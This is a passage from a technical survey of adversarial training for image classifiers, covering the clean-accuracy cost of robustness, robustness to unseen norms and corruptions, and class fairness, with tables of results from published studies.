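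An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. For instance, an attacked image of a horse can look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object. So a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the label on images this small.

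The often-repeated figure of 10% is probably too high as a measure of the attack's effect. The same raters also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean originals, which suggests that about three of the 9.5 points they lost were not due to the attack. Even the 7.3% is a rough estimate, because it comes from three raters in one research group.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and human accuracy to 96.46%. But the network had misclassified every image removed, so its score could only go up. Other networks would need their own attacked images and raters, which makes the corrected score hard to use on a leaderboard.

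The human figure and the fitted plateau are less than a point apart, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the share of invalid images depends on the network under attack. If a network classified images exactly as people do, an attack could fool it only by changing what people see, so every successful attack would produce an invalid image. Earlier work they cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a better network could therefore push the human figure below 90%.

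The weaker attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Dong and colleagues blame this kind of label noise for robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training too, but there are hundreds of millions of generated images, too many for human raters to sort.

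## The cost in clean accuracy, and perturbations that raise it

Even the most robust networks misclassify more unaltered images than good ordinary networks do. This matters in practice because most of a classifier's inputs don't come from attackers. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is inevitable. Some have also used worst-case perturbations to make models more accurate on ordinary inputs.

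### How large the cost is

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but leave out the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. VanillaBench adds that figure for the 186 models on RobustBench. Bunzel compared each robust model with several ordinary ones, and the measured loss of clean accuracy varies greatly with the choice of reference. The table gives the mean loss in percentage points.

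| Dataset and norm | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Matching models by architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and gives the headline range of 3.5 to 17.5 points of lost clean accuracy. But for 94 of the 184 matches, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact network and used that of a related one.

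The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high, because Bunzel seems to compare at least one CIFAR-100 model with a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel lists it as 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is what VanillaBench gives for a WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The main CIFAR-100 reference, a WRN-28-10, reaches only 80.75%, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is safer, though it rests on ten models. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. In one, the stated maximum clean accuracy for robust CIFAR-10 models is 64%, although the mean is 87.5%.

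Even an exact match is not a controlled experiment, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models under the ℓ∞ budget used extra training data and the ImageNet references come from an older training recipe. The true loss in clean accuracy may therefore be somewhat larger. Still, the 7.9-point loss for CIFAR-10 matches the one Mądry and colleagues originally found relative to ordinary training.

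The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 25 points behind the best ordinary model of the time in 2019, and just under 14 points behind in 2024.

### The argument that the cost is inevitable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3/√d times the label.

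With d = 10,000, that mean is 0.03, so a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 6/√d, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the correct sign only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature gets 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

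Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination can have a robust accuracy more than 19 times its clean error rate. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%.

The factor of 19 arises because two kinds of example look the same to the classifier. When an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature is attacked, its strong feature stays at +1 and its weak features average about −0.03. A clean example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature also has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average about −0.03, so the classifier must treat both alike. The attacked kind is 19 times as common (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

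The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. It also applies only when the attack is large enough. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 1/√d, the average of the weak features would still have the correct sign 97.7% of the time, so a classifier could use them with little loss of robustness.

### Objections

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. If all images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, an image altered within the budget stays closer to its original than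 to any image of another class, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest image is always right. They also found enough separation in MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two unrelated photographs, whatever their subjects, will nearly always differ by more than 0.06 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers. The classifier in the proof also needs access to every possible member of every class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution.

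A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks, each with a perfectly robust classifier. The sign of one input number gives the label, so a simple algorithm can learn to classify clean examples perfectly. But this doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from data.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the trade-off, and their experiments partly support this. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES with β = 3. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points and PGD accuracy by 2.4. If both accuracies can rise together, at least some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. But the CIFAR-10 network without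 dropout had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so dropout may have helped mostly by reducing robust overfitting.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that when data is finite, extra training points can reduce clean accuracy even if their labels are correct. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃. A learner has seen one example, (0, 0, 1) with y = 1, and chooses the smallest weights that fit it, which are (0, 0, 1). Now add the altered copy (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1).

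The weight on x₁ is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂ has moved away from its true value of 0. If x₁ has variance 1 in ordinary data and x₂ has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough data would determine all three weights, and this increase would disappear.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. Min and colleagues (2020) proved for a simple model that under small perturbations the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, so both findings could be right if the two groups measured different parts of this curve.

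Robust self-training, the method that Carmon and colleagues used to exploit unlabelled images, also reduces the cost. Raghunathan and colleagues measured both accuracies with 500,000 such images:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
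| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

For a fair comparison, the ordinary network must get the same extra images. The clean accuracy lost to PGD training then falls from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Min and colleagues also proved that the trade-off persists even with infinite data if the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget seems to allow this for some images, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 7.3% of the test images no longer fitted their labels after an attack on their best model. This is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an altered horse can look like a dog and still be far, pixel by pixel, from every photograph of a dog in the dataset.

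### Evidence that would separate the explanations

One large experiment could mostly distinguish between three explanations for the gap in clean accuracy. Researchers would train pairs of identical networks, one ordinarily and one adversarially, on growing sets of real images and at several perturbation budgets, and ask people to label the attacked images. If a shortage of data causes the gap, it should close as the sets grow. If the gap arises because perturbations cross class boundaries, it should persist only at large budgets, and mainly in classes where the attack changes what people see. If it arises because photographs contain something like the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues, it should persist even at budgets where people notice no change.

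The most robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean accuracy, while ordinary wide residual networks reach 95% to 96%. The gap has narrowed from about eight points in 2017 to about two, and much of that progress came from training on generated images. This favours the explanation that the gap comes from limited training data, but only weakly, because the ordinary networks might also have improved with those images.

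### Attempts to close the gap

**Mixing two classifiers.** Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, leave both kinds of training alone and combine a finished robust classifier with a finished ordinary one. The combined probability of each class is

(1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust, with α at least ½

The ordinary model's probabilities are first replaced with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. When the two models disagree, the combined prediction is certain to follow the robust model if that model's two highest probabilities differ by more than (1 − α)/α. For α = 0.6, this threshold is 0.67. If the robust model's two highest probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the combined prediction follows the robust model. If they are 0.50 and 0.30, and the ordinary model chooses the second class, the combined prediction follows the ordinary model.

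This works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS widens this difference in confidence by transforming the robust model's raw scores with a formula with only three adjustable numbers. Once the scores have been collected by attacking a sample of images, searching 512 combinations of these numbers takes seconds on a laptop.

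The mixed model reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. Replacing probabilities with only a choice of class removes gradients that attacks can use, as in OpenAI's "airplane" thought experiment, so Bai and colleagues had to design stronger attacks for their tests. The mixed model has to run two networks, and it reduces the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness without making the robust network itself more accurate.

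**Helper examples.** In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the data than necessary in some directions. To limit this, their method adds helper examples with deliberately wrong labels. They report higher clean accuracy without any loss of robustness. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) make a similar claim for helpers obtained during attack generation with almost no extra computation. They use these helpers alongside remedies for robust overfitting, since the remedies alone can lower clean accuracy further.

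In *Robust Alignment* (2026), Wang and colleagues build on their finding that perturbing images very close to the decision boundary adds almost nothing to robustness. Their method, RAAT, weakens the attack on those images. It also makes two randomly augmented versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. An extra loss trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

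The table compares these approaches on CIFAR-100. The first three rows are for a ResNet-18 and the last two are for much stronger models, so results are comparable only within each group.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Helper examples | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| Best single robust model | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

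Training with helper examples lowers robustness by 1.3 points here, which doesn't fit the original claim, although the figures for helper examples and PGD training come from separate experiments. RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy, but its advantage shrinks on a larger network. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it scored 87.54% on clean images and 51.76% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for PGD training. The variant RAAT++ traded clean accuracy for robustness, scoring 82.80% on clean images and 52.10% under AutoAttack.

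Wang and colleagues rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, which weights the two equally, though few users would. Of the three approaches, mixing has by far the largest effect on clean accuracy.

### Perturbations that raise accuracy

Training against some perturbations does not lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on rotated and shifted images, choosing the most damaging of ten random versions of each image. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy on the worst rotation and shift found by a search rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Real photographs already vary in angle and position, so a network that learns to ignore such changes also does better on new photographs.

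Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small input change that most alters the model's output, measured by KL divergence, and trains the model to give the same output before and after the change. This needs no labels, so the method can use unlabelled data to smooth the model's predictions around real inputs. The attack starts from a tiny random displacement, computes one gradient there, and moves the full distance in the gradient's direction. TRADES later combined a similar penalty with a multi-step attack and a larger perturbation budget.

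**AdvProp**, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), trains a network on clean and attacked images together. Each kind of image has its own batch-normalization layers, and the two kinds share all other weights. At test time the network uses only the batch-normalization layers for clean images.

For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An equal mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Normalizing with those statistics gives clean images a mean of −0.71 instead of 0, so the later layers receive shifted inputs. Separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images avoid this. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points.

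FreeLB and SMART apply adversarial training to text. A word can't change by a small amount, so both methods perturb embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words inside the model. FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several gradient steps on the embeddings, then updates the weights once, using the average of the weight gradients from every step. It raised the average score of the language model BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

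SMART (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) is a method for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task. Like virtual adversarial training, it penalizes the difference between the model's outputs with and without a small perturbation. It also penalizes how much each update changes the model's outputs, because a large model can easily overfit a small fine-tuning dataset.

Sharpness-aware minimization (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) also uses a worst-case search to raise clean accuracy, but it perturbs the weights, not the inputs. It works like adversarial weight perturbation, a remedy for robust overfitting, but trains on clean images instead of attacked ones.

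### Why the same operation helps or costs

The task of Tsipras and colleagues suggests one reason. In a linear model, an attack with budget ε can reverse any feature whose average signal is smaller than ε, so adversarial training tends to drop such features. They saw this on MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to very weak features and a robust one gave them none.

Dropping weak features improves clean accuracy when there are few training examples, because many of those features match the labels only by chance. As the training set grows, more of them carry real information, and dropping them lowers accuracy. A small perturbation budget removes only the weakest features, which is usually safer when the goal is clean accuracy.

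Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison includes robust consistency training, which extends virtual adversarial training to the full 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10. With the unlabelled images, it reached 56.5% accuracy under PGD but only 83.2% on clean images, 12 points below ordinary training without the unlabelled images.

Budget size can't be the whole explanation, because AdvProp's default attack on ImageNet uses 4/255, the same budget as the RobustBench models that lose 8.5 points on average. The results differ because a network from standard adversarial training must handle both clean and attacked images with one set of weights and statistics. AdvProp uses attacked images to train the shared weights, then discards the normalization layers fitted to those images.

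## Attacks the model was not trained on

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and the robustness it provides applies mainly to the kind of perturbation used in training. Nearly all the figures so far come from tests that use the same norm and budget as the training attack, but a real attacker may also warp an image, change its colours or cover part of it.

### What counts as an unseen attack

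A model generalizes to an unseen threat model if it resists alterations that lie outside the limits of its training attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, add that the designer of the defence must not know the attack and that the correct label must stay the same. Other common tests change something else:

- A stronger attack within the same budget, such as AutoAttack instead of PGD, searches the same set of alterations more thoroughly.
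- A larger budget adds more of the same kind of alteration, for instance changes of 16 pixel levels instead of eight.
- A natural shift, such as fog or blur, changes the image without anyone choosing the change to fool the model.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, sort tests by whether the designer knows all, some or none of the attacks. They consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because future attackers can use today's attacks as well as new ones.

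### Why one norm doesn't cover another

Training against the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 does not fully cover an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, even though the ℓ∞ attack can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74 (8/255 × √3072). An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole 0.5 on one number in the image and change it by about 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only eight. The ℓ∞ region is a cube centered on the original image, with corners at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 and faces only 8/255 away.

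The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, differs even more. Its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to move twelve input values across their full range.

A linear classifier needs different weights to resist ℓ∞ attacks than to resist ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it does least damage when the classifier relies on a few strong inputs. The most effective ℓ1 attack changes only the input with the largest absolute weight, so it does least damage when the classifier spreads its weights over many inputs.

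### How models trained on one norm fare

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, trained a ResNet-18 on ℓ∞ attacks and measured 48.1% robust accuracy under ℓ∞, 59.7% under ℓ2 and only 6.3% under ℓ1. They also tested larger networks on attacks that no norm describes well. In the table, the attacker optimizes the fog and snow to cause errors, the elastic attack warps the image, and the JPEG attack alters its compressed form. The last column counts only the images that the network classifies correctly under all eight attacks, three of which are not shown.

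| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Few pixels | Fog | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 47.3% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.9% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 59.4% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2 | 87.8% | 13.2% | 44.9% | 22.1% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| ℓ1 | 83.5% | 40.9% | 35.6% | 20.6% | 53.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |

ℓ∞ training helps a great deal against snow and warping, but under fog the ℓ∞-trained network does worse than the ordinary one. Its lower clean accuracy could account for that difference.

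Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark from six attacks (ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a striped texture). For each attack, they add up a model's accuracy at six strengths and divide it by the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as the best model trained on that attack. The results below are for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets in pixel levels.

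| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ | Mean score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8, and ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 levels adds 17 points to the ℓ∞ score but lowers the mean score for the other attacks by almost five. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore choose the model that does worse on average against the others. ℓ2 training is the better starting point here, and adding ℓ∞ attacks to it doubles the compute and gains only 0.1 points. AugMix, which blends random augmentations of an image, gives some protection without adversarial training. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its clean accuracy.

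MultiRobustBench tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against more attacks, with nine types at 20 strengths each. It also scores each model against a specialist, here a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The best average score is 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with extra data. A network trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, scores nearly as high, at 65.44.

The highest score any model gets on its worst attack is 3.30. Even if the specialist had perfect accuracy, that model would classify only 3.3% of images correctly, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The measure is harsh because one strong setting out of 180 determines it, but a real attacker would also pick the setting that works.

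Elastic attacks were the hardest type, and no model scored above 38.48 on them. The much better elastic results in Croce and Hein's table probably reflect a weaker setting. Kang and colleagues found that an ℓ2-trained model seemed to resist small warps but failed on larger ones.

Some lessons from single-norm training did not carry over. After training with a perceptual budget (explained below), Dai and colleagues' smaller ResNets generally scored higher than their larger ones. Synthetic images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score.

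### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. They use the task of Tsipras and colleagues. As before, the version here has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features that each average 0.03 times the label.

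An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features, which averages 300, by only 2.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

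By the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy, which it could also reach by always giving the same answer. The proof pairs examples that have opposite labels. In an example labelled +1 whose strong feature is right, the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features. In an example labelled −1 whose strong feature is right, the ℓ1 attacker flips that feature. Both now have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03, so the classifier can't tell them apart and must get one wrong. The same pairing works for examples whose strong feature is wrong.

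The result depends on budgets large enough to reverse the features. If the ℓ1 budget were 0.9, the strong feature would keep its sign, and a classifier using only that feature would have 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real data. They prove a similar conflict between ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

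Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a milder conflict. Separate networks, each trained on one type of attack, reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. The best single network trained on both reached 61.1% when the attacker could choose either type for each image, about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a conflict. This network classified all its attacked training images correctly, so a shortage of training data may explain part of the gap.

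An attacker can also combine attacks by using part of each budget. A network trained on both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them.

### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several attacks. MAX attacks each image once per norm and trains on the version with the highest loss. AVG trains on all the versions. With three norms, each method takes about three times as much compute as ordinary adversarial training.

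*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* merges the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one gradient and uses it to derive a candidate move for each norm. The ℓ∞ move changes every input value by the same amount, the ℓ2 move follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 move changes only the values with the largest slopes. MSD clips or projects each candidate into the budget for its norm, keeps the one with the highest loss, and continues from there. This takes about twice the compute of ordinary adversarial training.

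Croce and Hein compared these methods on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. E-AT is their own method.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
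| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, MAX loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, but gains almost 38 points against an attacker who can choose any of the three norms. Compared with a network trained only on ℓ1, it loses about 11 points under ℓ1 attacks. AVG preserves clean accuracy but loses more than MAX under ℓ∞ attacks.

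In the original MSD experiments on CIFAR-10, MSD reached 47.0% robust accuracy against all attacks, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. In Croce and Hein's results, MAX did as well as MSD. MAX probably scored lower in the earlier experiments because it was hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried for MAX exceeded 40% robust accuracy, while about 40% of those tried for MSD exceeded 50%.

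On MNIST, a network can resist ℓ∞ attacks by ignoring any pixel value below a threshold, because most pixels are black and an ℓ∞ attacker can't raise them past it. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so gradient-based attacks don't find these changes. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against all three norms learned this thresholding, and it classified only about half of the test images correctly under gradient-free attacks. PGD training can therefore mask gradients for some norms even when it gives real robustness for another.

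*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that robust test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still falls when training and testing cover all three norms. More training examples or a stronger signal in the data reduced the error.

### Fine-tuning and updating a defence

E-AT (extreme norms adversarial training) trains on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks but leaves out ℓ2 attacks, because robustness to the first two should also give ℓ2 robustness. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions together contain every ℓ2 perturbation only up to a size of about 0.22. But a linear classifier that resists both attacks also resists every weighted average of their perturbations, and these averages include every ℓ2 perturbation up to about 0.61, which covers the usual budget of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but in tests their ℓ2 robustness roughly followed this rule.

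For each mini-batch, E-AT runs either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attack, and more often chooses the one with the higher recent error. If the errors are 90% and 50%, it picks the one with the higher error 64% of the time. An epoch of E-AT took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for ℓ∞ training and 466 for MAX.

E-AT needs little training, so it is practical to convert an existing model. Three epochs raised an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18's accuracy against all three norms from 7.7% to 42.2%, while lowering its clean accuracy by one point and its ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.8 points. A WRN-70-16 improved from 8.1% to 51.2% against all three norms but lost 11.3 points under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised a small vision transformer's accuracy against all three norms from 2.7% to 26.7%, but its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

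Fine-tuning is also a natural way to update a defence when a new attack appears, but it can undo earlier training. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same WRN-70-16 on ℓ1 attacks alone, its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Updates should therefore include the old attacks as well as the new one. Even then, the defence improves only after someone has found the new attack. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Go-playing programs have the same problem with new strategies, as do language models with unseen prompts.

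### A budget based on perception

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) try to limit how different an altered image looks, rather than using several norms. They measure this difference with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes both images through a neural network, rescales the activations in each layer, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the two sets of activations. In a study with online workers, this distance matched human judgements well across seven types of attack.

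The training attack raises the margin loss and subtracts a penalty for any distance beyond the budget:

margin loss − λ · max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

On the 100-class ImageNet subset, Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks against an attacker who could choose between ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping, recolouring and JPEG attacks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) kept 32.5% accuracy without training on any of the five, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

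The loss in clean accuracy from PAT varies by model. MultiRobustBench lists a PAT network for CIFAR-10 at 71.58% clean accuracy, while one that Croce and Hein tested has 82.6%. In their test, that network classified 8.0% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 15.9% for an E-AT network with 79.1% clean accuracy. The networks had different architectures, but the result still weakens the case for a perceptual budget over a good mixture of norms. PAT also depends on how closely LPIPS matches human vision, and an attacker can search for images where the two differ.

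### Natural corruptions and shifted data

Adversarial training gives some protection against random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that increasing the smallest ℓ2 change that can fool a classifier provably makes it more robust to such noise. Results for other corruptions conflict. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ training could sharply reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog or altered contrast. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that training in ℓp norms improves both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images if the perturbation budget is well chosen. This training also does better than adding Gaussian noise to the training images, which makes the network overfit to one noise level.

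Croce and Hein's figures fit the view that the details of training matter. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, accuracy was 71.6% for an ordinary network, 72.6% after ℓ∞ training and 79.2% after ℓ2 training. Corruption lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 22.8 points and the ℓ∞-trained network's by only 9.3, but the ℓ∞-trained network was 12.5 points less accurate on clean images, so its accuracy on corrupted images was only one point higher. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one model and reports consistently better results on corrupted CIFAR images than earlier adversarial training methods.

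A harder test is to attack images that also come from a shifted distribution. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several domains and found that their robustness carried over to an unseen domain. Visual similarity between the domains was a poor predictor of how well it carried over.

Robust models usually lose some robustness on shifted data. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 706 robust models and found an almost linear relation between performance on ordinary and on shifted data, so a developer can roughly predict one from the other. Robustness fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, 31% for those trained on ℓ2 attacks, and 24% for ImageNet models.

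## Side effects on fairness, calibration, privacy and learned features

Adversarial training changes which classes a network gets wrong, the confidence it assigns to its predictions, how much it reveals about its training data and which features it relies on, although none of these properties appears in the training objective. Two networks can differ in all four and still have the same clean and robust accuracy, which are averages over a whole test set.

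### Fairness between classes

Fairness here means that a model is about equally accurate on every class, on clean images and under attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*To be Robust or to be Fair*, 2020) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain differences in accuracy between classes.

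| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network had a robust error of 100% on all four classes. Adversarial training lowered this by 66 percentage points for cars but only 17 for cats, and it also reduced clean accuracy far more for cats than for cars.

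Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two Gaussian classes of unequal spread. In a one-dimensional version, class A has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the lowest average error is at −0.34, where the two densities are equal. It misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B.

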